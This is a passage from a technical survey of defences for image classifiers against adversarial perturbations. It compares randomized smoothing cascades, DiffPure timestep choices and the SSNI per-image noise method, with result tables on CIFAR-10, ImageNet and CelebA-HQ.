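The certified radius must be small enough that no attack within it can change the answer of a vote at a larger σ. Suppose the vote at σ = 1.0 has no majority, with "dog" on at most 30% of copies, and the vote at σ = 0.5 returns "cat" with p = 0.9. The second vote alone would give a radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. But an attacker could also try to give "dog" a majority at σ = 1.0, which takes a change of at least 1.0 × Φ⁻¹(0.7) = 0.52. The certified radius is the smaller of the two, 0.52.

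Jeong and Shin's ImageNet results use a different classifier from Carlini and colleagues', so the single-σ figures are lower than in the earlier table.

| Noise levels | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 only | 78.8 | 61.4 | – | – | – |
| 0.5 only | 65.8 | 52.2 | 38.6 | 23.6 | – |
| 1.0 only | 30.6 | 25.8 | 20.6 | 17.0 | 12.6 |
| Cascade of 0.5 and 0.25 | 75.0 | 52.6 | 39.0 | 22.8 | – |
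| Cascade of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25 | 69.0 | 42.4 | 26.6 | 19.0 | 14.6 |

Adding σ = 0.25 as a fallback to σ = 0.5 gains 9 points at radius 0 and changes little elsewhere. The three-level cascade beats σ = 1.0 at every radius, but it certifies 12 points fewer than σ = 0.5 at radius 1.0. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) explains that the cascade stops at the largest σ that produces a majority, even a slim one. An image with p = 0.55 at σ = 1.0 and p = 0.95 at σ = 0.5 therefore gets a radius of 0.13 instead of 0.82.

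The cascade's other weakness is that nothing later can correct a confident mistake. On CIFAR-10, the vote at σ = 1.0 had no majority on 43.8% of pictures and was confidently wrong on 7.6%. The cascade reduced the share without a majority to 5.0% but raised the share of confident mistakes to 14.5%. Jeong and Shin therefore fine-tune the denoiser to produce varied outputs when it would otherwise settle on a wrong class. This raised the three-level ImageNet cascade's accuracy at radius 0 from 69.0% to 72.5%.

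Jeong and Shin also object to the usual practice of reporting certified accuracy at the best σ for each radius. No real classifier achieves the resulting curve, since that would require choosing the right σ for each image in advance.

Sun and colleagues use a small network to predict the best σ for each picture from a short list, instead of working downwards. This network is itself smoothed with a fixed σ, so its prediction also has a certified radius. An ordinary vote at the predicted σ then labels the picture. The final radius is the smaller of the two radii, and the failure probabilities add. Certifying a CIFAR-10 picture with 10,000 copies took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for a single σ and an average of 20.2 for the cascade.

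The paper reports that its method certifies more ImageNet images than the cascade, with relative gains of 8.6% at radius 0.5, 17.1% at 1.0 and 9.1% at 1.5. The gains look smaller in its single-σ results.

| Method (ImageNet, 10,000 copies) | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5, no fine-tuning | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0, no fine-tuning | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
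| Cascade, fine-tuned denoiser | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Predicted σ, no fine-tuning | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Predicted σ, fine-tuned classifier | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

A fixed σ of 0.5 with no fine-tuning has higher certified accuracy than the predicted σ at every radius up to 1.5, and at radius 2.0 both the cascade and a fixed σ of 1.0 do better. The predicted σ is useful to a defender who wants reasonable accuracy at small radii and some certificates at large ones from a single classifier. A defender concerned with one attack size would do better to fix σ for that size. The predicted σ compares better on CIFAR-10 at the largest radii, where the fine-tuned version certifies 6.65% of images at radius 2.0, compared with 4.89% for σ = 1.0 and 5.31% for the cascade.

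*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) keeps the total amount of noise the same for every picture and varies how the method uses it. The reverse process starts from pure noise, and each step down to t* steers it towards the input by a noisy amount. The proof uses differential privacy, a theory of how much a noisy output can reveal, to keep the total these steps reveal about the input below a limit fixed in advance. For Gaussian noise, the values of 1/σ² add up, so four separately noised looks at the input at σ = 1.0 reveal as much as one at σ = 0.5. Later looks can depend on what earlier ones showed, which an ordinary vote does not allow.

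### Outside the certified radius

A certificate guarantees that the label will not change within the certified radius, though the label may still be wrong. Researchers can check the labels on test images, but in deployment a confident mistake receives a certified radius just as a correct answer does.

The guarantee also applies only to the vote, so it does not cover a defence that purifies and classifies a single copy. At the edge of the radius, the proof only ensures that the right label has a share of at least one half, so a single copy could be wrong half the time. The vote must also draw fresh noise after the attacker has fixed the picture, because an attacker who knew the draws in advance, as in Liu and Wei's test, could tune the picture against those copies.

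The gap between certified and empirical accuracy is largest for ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74, so an ℓ2 certificate needs at least that radius to cover them all. Sun and colleagues measured 7.32% certified accuracy at radius 1.75 with σ = 1.0 and no fine-tuning, and 0% with the two smaller values of σ. DiffPure keeps about 46% accuracy under strong attacks at the same ℓ∞ budget, but has no guarantee.

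The guarantee is harder still to obtain on ImageNet. A budget of 4/255 on a 224 by 224 image allows a perturbation of length 6.09. With 10,000 noisy copies, certifying that length would require σ to be at least 1.9 and the classifier to give every copy the same label. On the linear schedule, that σ corresponds to t* = 0.52, where a quarter of the image's contrast remains. Keeping σ at 1.0 would take about 12 billion copies.

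Other kinds of noise don't seem to remove this dependence on dimension. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) prove in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that if noise guarantees ℓ∞ robustness for every possible classifier, its variance in nearly every pixel must grow in proportion to the number of pixel values. In large enough images, the noise overwhelms the content. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) finds that when noise is drawn independently for each pixel from other distributions, the guarantee depends on dimension in much the same way as with Gaussian noise.

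Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise, but in practice the benefit is modest. At σ = 1.0, Sun and colleagues measured 56.0% accuracy at radius 0 on ImageNet and 48.0% on CIFAR-10, although the largest perturbation that the usual ℓ∞ budget allows is 3.5 times as long on ImageNet. Blum and colleagues' result covers only guarantees that hold for every classifier. A proof that used specific facts about the classifier and denoiser might need less noise, but it would have to establish those facts for networks with hundreds of millions of parameters.

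## One timestep against attacks of different sizes and kinds

A certificate covers every attack within its ℓ2 radius. The designers of an uncertified purifier choose t* by testing against one assumed attack, but a real attacker may use a larger perturbation or a different kind. Published tests suggest that purification with a single t* works much better against other kinds of attack than adversarial training does, at least when the new perturbation is no larger in ℓ2 norm than the assumed one. Attacks that recolour or smoothly reshape a picture are much harder to defend against this way.

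### How far the setting moved between tasks

Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.15 on ImageNet. On CelebA-HQ, a dataset of celebrity portraits, they used 0.4 and 0.5. The CelebA-HQ classifiers predict a yes-or-no attribute, such as whether the person wears glasses.

| Task | ℓ∞ budget | t* | σ | Contrast left | σ ÷ largest change to one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 95% | 5.4 |
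| ImageNet | 4/255 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 89% | 16.6 |
| CelebA-HQ | 16/255 | 0.4 | 2.03 | 44% | 16.2 |
| CelebA-HQ | 16/255 | 0.5 | 3.41 | 28% | 27.2 |

Attack size does not explain these settings. The ImageNet attack is half as large as the CIFAR-10 attack, yet Nie and colleagues added 1.5 times as much noise. This is probably mostly because ImageNet pictures are larger, and features in a larger picture survive more noise. The portraits are similar in size to the ImageNet photographs, but their attack budget is four times as large and their σ, at t* = 0.4, is 3.9 times as large. This nearly proportional increase may be a coincidence, because the two classification tasks differ so much.

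The choice of timestep depends on image content even when image size and attack budget are fixed. Lee and Kim ran DiffPure at t* = 0.075 on SVHN, whose images are the same size as CIFAR-10's, against the same 8/255 attack.

In 2022 tests under AutoAttack on ImageNet, DiffPure at t* = 0.15 had 40.93% robust accuracy with a ResNet-50 classifier, 3 points more than the best adversarially trained ResNet-50. With DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, it had 43.18%, almost 8 points more than adversarial training. *ADBM* later tested DiffPure with full gradients at the same timestep and budget on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset. Its robust accuracy was 22.2%, although classifying among 100 classes should be easier than among 1,000.

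The portraits are the only high-resolution task for which Nie and colleagues print results at two timesteps.

| Question | t* | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy (BPDA+EOT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses? | 0.4 | 93.87 ± 0.18 | 89.47 ± 1.18 |
| Glasses? | 0.5 | 93.77 ± 0.30 | 90.63 ± 1.10 |
| Smiling? | 0.4 | 89.78 ± 0.14 | 55.73 ± 0.97 |
| Smiling? | 0.5 | 87.62 ± 0.22 | 59.12 ± 0.37 |

For glasses, the two settings perform about equally well. For smiling, the larger timestep lowers standard accuracy by 2.2 points and raises robust accuracy by 3.4 points. If all mistakes are equally bad, the larger timestep is better only when about 39% or more of the pictures are attacked, since 2.16/(2.16 + 3.39) = 0.39. The two comparisons on CIFAR-10 gave similar thresholds, 34% and 40%.

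A smile is a small change around the mouth and eyes, so heavy noise can hide it, and the denoiser may then generate a different expression. Random guessing would be correct half the time, so 55.73% is a poor result. The true figures are probably lower still, because BPDA is a weak attack on diffusion purifiers. On CIFAR-10, Lee and Kim measured 81.45% robust accuracy for DiffPure under BPDA and 46.84% under PGD+EOT.

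### What a doubled attack requires

As shown in the theory section, the KL divergence between a noised picture and its noised attacked copy is ‖a‖²/(2σ²), where a is the perturbation. Doubling the size of the perturbation quadruples ‖a‖², so σ has to double to keep the divergence the same. On CIFAR-10, t* = 0.1 is used against 8/255 attacks and corresponds to σ = 0.34. A 16/255 attack therefore needs σ = 0.68, which the noise schedule reaches at t* = 0.19.

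| ℓ∞ budget | σ for the same divergence | t* | Contrast left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.085 | 0.02 | 99.6% |
| 4/255 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 99% |
| 8/255 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 95% |
| 16/255 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 83% |
| 32/255 | 1.36 | 0.32 | 59% |
| 64/255 | 2.72 | 0.46 | 34% |

At the bottom of the table, the timestep grows more slowly than the attack because σ rises faster and faster with t*. The loss of contrast grows faster than the attack. Contrast falls by 4 points when the attack goes from 4/255 to 8/255, and by 24 points when it goes from 16/255 to 32/255.

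A constant divergence can still be large. At t* = 0.1 and 8/255 it is about 52 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), so the noised versions of the clean and attacked pictures are still easy to tell apart. Suppose an observer has both pictures and must say which one a noised copy came from. The two distributions of noised copies are 3.48/0.34, or 10.2, standard deviations apart, so the observer would be wrong about once in six million tries. An error rate of one in ten would require σ = 1.36, or t* = 0.32.

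DiffPure works at t* = 0.1 anyway because the denoiser removes much of the perturbation that the noise leaves detectable. A constant divergence is therefore only a rough guide. In the one-number Gaussian example, what matters is the length of perturbation that survives purification. When the attack doubles, the surviving share has to halve to keep that length the same, which requires

new σ² = 2 · old σ² + σ0²,

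where σ0² is the data's variance along the direction of the attack. Starting again from t* = 0.1, this gives t* = 0.14 for a data variance of 0.01, 0.16 for 0.1 and 0.28 for 1. A doubled attack needs only a little more noise if it lies in a direction in which natural pictures hardly vary, and far more if it imitates natural variation.

The starting timestep also matters. Against attacks of size 8/255, Lee and Kim found the highest robust accuracy at 200 steps. Doubling σ from that value to match a 16/255 attack gives t* = 0.33, where a CIFAR-10 image keeps 57% of its contrast. Standard accuracy would probably be so low at that timestep that the best one against 16/255 is well below 0.33, and more of the attack would survive purification.

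Nie and colleagues' settings do not keep the divergence constant across datasets either. At full attack strength, the divergence is about 275 for a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture at t* = 0.15. For a 256 by 256 portrait, it is about 376 at t* = 0.4 and 133 at t* = 0.5. The constant-divergence rule is useful only for rescaling t* when nothing but the attack budget changes, and the result is a first guess that still needs testing.

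### Three attacks at one compromise setting

Nie and colleagues tested one timestep, 0.125, against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and StAdv attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 classifier. StAdv shifts pixels slightly within the image. The timestep is halfway between the best settings for ℓ∞ (0.1) and StAdv (0.15). The ℓ2 budget was 1.0, twice the usual one.

| Defence | Standard accuracy | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1.0 | StAdv, 0.05 |
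|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, t* = 0.125 | 88.2 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 55.0 |
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial training on ℓ2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
| Adversarial training on StAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |
| ADV. CRAIG, built for unseen attacks | 83.2 | 40.0 | 33.9 | 49.6 |

Each adversarially trained classifier did best against the attack it was trained on and very poorly against at least one other. DiffPure had the highest accuracy in every column, but against StAdv it beat the classifier trained on StAdv by only about a percentage point, well within the sampling error.

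The compromise seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly. DiffPure's 70.0% against ℓ∞ is close to the 70.64% it had at t* = 0.1, and its standard accuracy is about a point lower, although the classifiers differ. But Lee and Kim later showed that the attack used was too weak against ℓ∞, though not against ℓ2 at 0.5. The similarity between 70.0% against ℓ∞ and 70.9% against ℓ2 is therefore probably an artefact of the attack, and t* = 0.125 may protect much less well against ℓ∞ than against ℓ2.

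StAdv was the hardest attack for DiffPure even in this test. It shifts parts of an image by a fraction of a pixel, and the result closely resembles another natural image, so the change probably lies along the high-variance directions that purification mostly preserves.

### Stronger tests at a fixed timestep

*ADBM* reports the same kind of test with full gradients. It used 100 steps on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 150 on ImageNet-100, and kept the timestep the same for ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. The budgets for these attacks were 8/255, 12 and 1 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 4/255, 75 and 2 on ImageNet-100. An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot. The ADBM purifier, described in a later section, is a diffusion model fine-tuned on ℓ∞ attacks but not on the other two kinds.

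| Dataset and timestep | Defence | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 steps | DiffPure | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| | ADBM | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 |
| | Adversarial training on ℓ∞ | 70.7 | 8.5 | 29.0 |
| SVHN, 100 steps | DiffPure | 39.7 | 46.1 | 63.3 |
| | ADBM | 47.9 | 51.2 | 65.7 |
| | Adversarial training on ℓ∞ | 64.0 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| ImageNet-100, 150 steps | DiffPure | 22.2 | 55.5 | 58.4 |
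| | ADBM | 25.2 | 58.6 | 61.3 |
| | Adversarial training on ℓ∞ | 50.3 | 3.9 | 23.8 |

The rows for adversarial training show the classifier with the highest ℓ∞ accuracy on each dataset. These classifiers were tested with AutoAttack and the purifiers with PGD+EOT, in each case the stronger of the two attacks against that type of defence.

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure did worst against the ℓ∞ attack, the kind for which Nie and colleagues had chosen 100 steps. The ℓ2 attack is simply shorter, with a length of 1, while the ℓ∞ attack can reach 1.74. On ImageNet-100 the lengths are 2 and 6.09, and DiffPure's accuracies are further apart than on CIFAR-10. So these results are better evidence of how a fixed t* handles shorter attacks of another shape than of how it handles longer ones. The adversarially trained classifiers did worse against the shorter ℓ2 attack, and their accuracy fell by 27 to 59 points.

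DiffPure's results against ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 also give a rough comparison between budgets. With a budget of 0.5 and t* = 0.075, Lee and Kim measured robust accuracy of at least 79.45%, depending on the classifier. With a budget of 1 and t* = 0.1, *ADBM* reports 60.8%. Part of the drop may come from the sampler, since Lee and Kim used DiffPure's original random sampler, which takes 75 steps at t* = 0.075, and *ADBM* used DDIM with five steps. Keeping the divergence constant would have required t* = 0.148 for the larger budget, so the second test probably used too little noise.

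*ADBM* also tests attackers who know nothing about the purifier. On CIFAR-10, four such attacks at the usual ℓ∞ budget barely affected DiffPure, whose accuracy stayed above 90%. Four attacks outside the usual budgets did much more damage on ImageNet-100. DiffPure's standard accuracy there, 77.3% at 150 steps, fell to 38.4% against PI-FGSM, which perturbs patches of pixels together, and to 39.8% and 71.9% against two attacks that use a diffusion model to craft the perturbation. The better of two adversarially trained classifiers did worse against all three, with 29.4%, 28.5% and 49.8%.

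DiffPure did worst, at 30.1%, against NCF, an attack that changes the picture's colours. Nie and colleagues had warned that diffusion models are sensitive to colour and that DiffPure cannot defend against colour-related corruptions. A larger timestep is unlikely to help much, because the overall colour of a region is among the last things that noise hides, and nothing pushes the denoiser to restore the original colour if the new one is plausible.

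### Is a tuned purifier agnostic to the attack?

There is good reason to accept Nie and colleagues' claim that DiffPure is agnostic to the threat model, even though they use a different t* for different attacks. The defender can change t* at any time without retraining anything, and a badly chosen t* does limited harm. In *ADBM*'s sweep from 100 to 150 steps, robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks ranged from 42% to 49%. By contrast, an adversarially trained classifier can lose almost all its accuracy against a kind of attack it wasn't trained on.

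*MANI-Pure* (2025) uses the same default of 100 noising steps against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its PGD attack runs for 10 iterations with 10 noise draws each, while *ADBM*'s runs for 200 iterations with 20 draws each, which takes 40 times as many gradient computations. A fixed setting that looks adequate against *MANI-Pure*'s attack might not be adequate against *ADBM*'s.

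The objection to the claim is that researchers usually report each robust accuracy at the t* that suits the attack. *Purify++* (2023), for example, searches over noise levels and reports the one with the highest robust accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack at 8/255. DiffPure's two main results on CIFAR-10, 70.64% against ℓ∞ and 78.58% against ℓ2, come from two purifiers with different noise levels. A defender has to choose one purifier before the attacker chooses the attack. Jeong and Shin made the same objection to certified accuracy reported at the best σ for each radius.

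The mixed test at t* = 0.125 partly answers this objection because it uses one purifier against all three attacks. But Nie and colleagues had already covered ℓ∞, ℓ2 and StAdv in their CIFAR-10 sweep, so they were familiar with these attacks when they set the timestep, even though the diffusion model had not been trained on them.

Lee and Kim's objection that nobody can properly validate such settings applies to both sides. A purifier can work against many attacks because it isn't trained on them, but this also leaves the defender without a natural set of examples for choosing t*. A partial remedy would be to choose t* using some kinds of attack and report accuracy only on others. ADBM's ℓ1 results come close to this for DiffPure, because the 100 steps came from a sweep that did not include ℓ1.

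Nie and colleagues' claim is too broad. The purifier's weights don't depend on the attack, but choosing t* requires a guess about the attack's size and, to a lesser degree, its kind. A rough guess is enough for a defender who is worried about several small attacks of different shapes, and a purifier is then a better choice than a classifier trained against one of them. Against a known ℓ∞ attack, adversarial training still works far better.

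### Choosing t* without knowing the attack

When the attack is unknown, the defender can choose t* using standard accuracy, which falls steadily as t* grows and can be measured without an attack. The defender can decide how much standard accuracy to give up and use the largest timestep within that limit. In the CIFAR-10 sweep in *ADBM*, a defender who requires at least 89% standard accuracy would use 140 steps, where robust accuracy was 48.43%, compared with 42.16% at 100 steps.

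With a generous limit, this rule could lead to a timestep that is worse than a smaller one on both clean and robust accuracy, because robust accuracy also falls once t* is large enough, at about 200 steps in Lee and Kim's sweep. A test against one strong attack would reveal this, even if the real attacker uses another.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* uses the same idea to compare defences. It compares each purifier with a simpler defence, or a purifier with one fixed noise level, set to lose no more accuracy on unattacked inputs than the purifier being tested. The tests purify the input to an agent that looks at a web page and chooses one of five products. The attacker, who does not know about the purifier, alters one product photo by up to 64/255 per pixel, eight times the usual CIFAR-10 limit.

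A purifier that noises most of the page to t* = 0.2, and selected regions to 0.4, kept 85.0% accuracy on attacked pages and lost 3 points on clean ones. JPEG compression, coarser colours and added noise kept at most 40.0%, with the same clean loss or less. The 85.0% comes from 60 attacked pages and has a 95% interval of 76.7% to 92.5%. The table for doubled attacks would give t* = 0.46 at this attack budget, so a moderate timestep can work against a very large perturbation if the attacker has not prepared for purification. LoRID likewise kept about 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 32/255, even without its low-rank step, against an attacker who knew only the classifier.

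An attacker who prepares can undo much of that protection. The web-page study tested JPEG compression on photographs containing text, at a budget of 8/255. Compression at quality 20 kept 70.6% accuracy against perturbations optimised to survive qualities from 60 to 95. Adding a perturbation optimised for qualities from 10 to 95 lowered this to 58.5%. An attacker can use the same tactic against a purifier by guessing that t* is the usual 100 or 150 steps and optimising through a purifier at those settings. An unusual t* is therefore weak protection in itself.

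Estimating the attack's strength from each input would avoid having to guess it. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* builds on the observation that score norms rise with ε, and the next section examines its method. On the web pages, noise levels estimated from the input gave no more robustness than a fixed level when both reduced performance on clean inputs equally.

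Whatever rule the defender uses, they should measure the loss of clean accuracy on the kind of pictures the system will receive. On the photographs with text, purifying at full resolution lowered accuracy by 4.0 points. Shrinking the photographs to 256 by 256 first, with the same noise levels, lowered it by 35.7 points because the small lettering was lost. The loss also depends on how the system combines purified copies. It was 4.0 points with a majority vote over 20 copies and 10.8 points when the scores of 4 copies were averaged. A defender should therefore settle the resolution and the number of copies before choosing t*, since a smaller loss of clean accuracy leaves room for a larger timestep.

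## A timestep for each image: sample-specific noise injection

A defender who doesn't know how strong an attack is could try to estimate its strength from each image. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Yuhao Sun et al., ICML 2025) presents a method for this called sample-specific score-aware noise injection (SSNI). SSNI measures how unusual each image is according to a diffusion model and adds more noise to the more unusual ones. In the paper's main tests, it always raised standard accuracy and usually changed robust accuracy by less than a percentage point. In an independent test on web pages, however, a single fixed timestep gave much higher robust accuracy than SSNI at the same standard accuracy.

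### Do pictures need different timesteps?

The team ran DiffPure on individual CIFAR-10 pictures at several timesteps. For one picture, 100 steps removed too little of the attack, but for two others it was too many. The classifier labelled one of these two "frog" after 100 steps but correctly labelled it "dog" after 60.

Yuhao Sun's team concludes that heavy noise destroyed what the picture showed, but also remarks that the purified copies may look the same to a person. If they do, the dog is still visible after the extra noise. The noise more likely changed the fine detail that the denoiser generates, and the classifier responds differently to that detail.

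The examples also don't separate the effect of the timestep from luck, because each shows one purified copy per timestep and every purification draws new noise. Suppose the classifier gets a picture right on 70% of draws at both 60 and 100 steps. With a single trial at each, the picture would still come out right at 60 and wrong at 100 in 21% of cases (0.3 × 0.7). Trying more timesteps makes a chance success more likely. If a picture comes out right on half of all draws at every timestep, at least one of five trials at different timesteps succeeds 97% of the time, so someone looking at the results afterwards can almost always find a "best" timestep.

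Unlucky noise draws are common, as Lee and Kim's 8-point gain from combining 40 purified copies showed. A proper test would purify each image many times at each timestep, choose the image's best timestep using half of the draws, and measure accuracy on the other half. The SSNI paper doesn't report such a test, so the size of the possible gain from per-image timesteps is unknown, though it is very likely above zero because images differ in how much fine detail is needed to identify them.

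### Why the score norm rises with the attack

SSNI uses the score norm to choose a timestep without knowing the correct label. In the paper's test on a batch of CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD+EOT at budgets from 0 to 8/255, larger budgets gave larger score norms. Earlier work had used the norm only to tell attacked images from clean ones.

The one-number Gaussian example from the theory section shows where this signal comes from. The score of a noised value y is

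score = (√α · μ0 − y) / (1 − α + σ0²α),

so moving the picture by a fixed distance changes the score by an amount that depends on the data's variance σ0² in that direction. At step 10, a change along a direction with variance 0.01 moves the score more than 80 times as far as an equal change along a direction with variance 1. The score norm is therefore sensitive to changes that natural pictures rarely contain, and an ordinary pixel-wise attack contains plenty of them.

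The same formula shows a weakness of the score. It is most sensitive to perturbations along low-variance directions, which a purifier removes even with little noise. Extra noise would help far more against a perturbation along a direction with variance 0.1, but this changes the score only about an eighth as much as one along a direction with variance 0.01. Smooth, large-scale changes lie along high-variance directions and barely affect the score.

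Even if the score norm rises as one picture is attacked more strongly, it also may not rank different pictures correctly. A clean photograph of gravel probably has a higher norm than a clean photograph of the sky, and its norm could even exceed that of an attacked sky. SSNI would then add more noise to the clean gravel than to the attacked sky.

In an appendix, the team tries to prove that an image's score norm differs by more than any chosen amount between two timesteps that are far enough apart. The proof derives an upper bound on this difference but then uses it as a lower bound. The claim also fails at late timesteps, where the score approaches the negative of the image and its norm stops changing. The team concedes in a footnote that the analysis ignores adversarial noise and does not formally motivate SSNI, so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

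### From a score norm to a timestep

A diffusion network requires the noise level as an input to estimate a score, but the right level for an attacked image is unknown, and the norm of the score varies with the level. SSNI therefore uses the norm of the expected perturbation score (EPS), which an earlier method for detecting attacks introduced. EPS is the average of the scores computed after noising the image to levels drawn uniformly between 0 and 20 steps.

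The norm needs something to compare it with, so the team computed it for 5,000 clean pictures set aside from the training data. The paper gives two rules for turning the comparison into a timestep. The linear rule is

t(x) = t* · (norm − lowest) / (highest − lowest) + b,

where "lowest" and "highest" are the extremes over the 5,000 clean pictures and the new picture together, and b is a constant called the bias. The rule is fragile because it depends on extremes. Suppose the clean norms run from 100 to 300. With t* = 100 and b = 0, a picture with norm 200 gets 50 steps. If just one of the 5,000 clean pictures had a norm of 500, the same picture would get 25.

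The other rule uses an S-shaped curve and the mean μ of the clean norms:

t(x) = (t* + b) / (1 + exp(−(norm − μ)/τ)).

The temperature τ sets how sharply the timestep responds to the norm. The team chose τ = 20 because robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked there, so they tuned it against the attack they report. With t* = 100 and b = 0, the rule gives these timesteps. The last two columns show how much of a perturbation remains in the Gaussian example.

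| Score norm | Timestep (steps) | σ | Survives, data variance 0.01 | Survives, data variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ − 60 | 5 | 0.03 | 93% | almost 100% |
| μ − 20 | 27 | 0.10 | 50% | 99% |
| μ | 50 | 0.17 | 25% | 97% |
| μ + 20 | 73 | 0.25 | 14% | 94% |
| μ + 60 | 95 | 0.32 | 9% | 91% |

An average clean image gets half the usual noise, which is why standard accuracy improves. If an attack raises an image's norm by 60, the image gets nearly the full 100 steps. The rule works only if attacks raise the norm, because an attacked image whose norm stays at μ also gets only half the usual noise.

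At extreme values of τ, this rule reduces to two simpler defences. As τ grows, every picture gets the same timestep, (t* + b)/2. As τ shrinks towards zero, the rule becomes a detector that purifies pictures above μ with t* + b steps and leaves the rest unchanged. Because μ is the mean for clean pictures, it would purify roughly half of them.

The bias b lets both rules exceed t*, so that strongly attacked images can get more noise. In the linear rule, b also sets a minimum amount of noise. The S-shaped rule has no such minimum, because b only scales the curve up. With b = 30, that rule gives an average clean image 65 steps and has a maximum of 130, but an image with a very low norm still gets almost none.

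The SSNI paper proves that per-image timesteps can reproduce any shared timestep and also produce outputs that a shared one cannot. The same is true of any rule that varies t* from image to image, even a random one, so the proof is not evidence that the score norm is a good basis for choosing t*.

### Results under an attack that recomputes the timestep

The team added SSNI to DiffPure, GDMP (without its guidance towards the input) and Lee and Kim's eight-round schedule. They tested each on 512 images against an attacker who knows the reweighting rule and computes gradients through a shortened copy of the denoising process. The results below are for the S-shaped rule, with WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, averaged over three runs.

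| Test (PGD+EOT) | Purifier | Standard, shared t* | Standard, SSNI | Robust, shared t* | Robust, SSNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | DiffPure | 89.71 | 93.29 | 47.98 | 48.63 |
| | GDMP | 92.45 | 94.08 | 36.72 | 40.95 |
| | Eight rounds | 90.10 | 93.55 | 56.05 | 56.45 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | DiffPure | 91.80 | 93.95 | 82.81 | 82.75 |
| | GDMP | 92.45 | 94.08 | 82.29 | 82.49 |
| | Eight rounds | 90.10 | 93.55 | 83.66 | 84.05 |
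| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | DiffPure | 68.23 | 70.25 | 30.34 | 33.66 |
| | GDMP | 74.22 | 75.07 | 0.39 | 5.21 |
| | Eight rounds | 70.18 | 72.69 | 42.45 | 43.48 |

Standard accuracy rose in all fifteen comparisons, including six with the larger WideResNet-70-16, by 0.85 to 4.43 points. Robust accuracy changed by −0.39 to +4.82 points, and by less than 1 point in nine comparisons. With 512 images, a gain of 3.58 points is about 18 images and a gain of 0.65 points is about three. The smallest gain, 0.06 points, is one more image classified correctly in one of the three runs. The improvement in standard accuracy is therefore convincing, but most of the changes in robust accuracy could be noise.

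SSNI raised standard accuracy by 3.58 points while keeping robust accuracy level, which is still an achievement. In *ADBM*'s sweep from 100 to 150 steps, robust accuracy rose about 1.5 points for each point of standard accuracy lost. At that rate, lowering a shared timestep enough to gain 3.58 points of standard accuracy would lose about 5.5 points of robust accuracy. The comparison is rough, since the sweep used a different sampler and larger timesteps. The SSNI paper doesn't directly compare SSNI with a shared timestep that has the same standard accuracy.

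SSNI raised GDMP's robust accuracy the most. On CIFAR-10, GDMP's four rounds of 36 steps add only about as much noise as noising once to step 75, and on ImageNet it uses one round of 45 steps. A purifier that adds too little noise has the most to gain from adding more to attacked images. Even with SSNI, GDMP stayed 7 points below plain DiffPure against the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ attack, and its 5.21% on ImageNet is too low to be useful in practice.

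The ImageNet attack was lighter than the CIFAR-10 one, with 20 iterations instead of 200 and at most ten network calls per gradient. The example ImageNet command in tmlr-group's *SSNI* code repository sets 200 iterations, so running it as written would produce a heavier attack than the one used for the published figures.

SSNI also did slightly better under three other attacks on CIFAR-10, gaining 0.21 to 2.41 points across the three purifiers. One of these attacks is called DiffAttack but is different from the 2023 attack of that name. It alters a diffusion model's compressed representation of the image. Under BPDA+EOT, the eight-round schedule lost 1.10 points, while the other two purifiers gained. With a small vision transformer as the classifier, robust accuracy rose by 1.4 to 2.5 points.

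### Which parts of the method matter

The linear rule raised standard accuracy by about as much as the S-shaped one, but it lowered robust accuracy by 0.13 to 4.11 points in all six tests against the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ attack. Adding less noise ordinarily produces this trade-off. The shape of the curve therefore matters a good deal, but there is no theoretical guidance for choosing it. The SSNI paper lists better reweighting functions, perhaps learned from data, as future work.

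Averaging over noise levels also matters. Replacing EPS with the norm of a single score still raised standard accuracy, by 1 to 3.5 points with the S-shaped rule, but it lowered robust accuracy below that of the shared timestep for all three purifiers.

| Purifier (CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255) | Robust, shared t* | Robust, single score | Robust, EPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 47.98 | 47.20 | 48.63 |
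| GDMP | 36.72 | 34.24 | 40.95 |
| Eight rounds | 56.05 | 55.47 | 56.45 |

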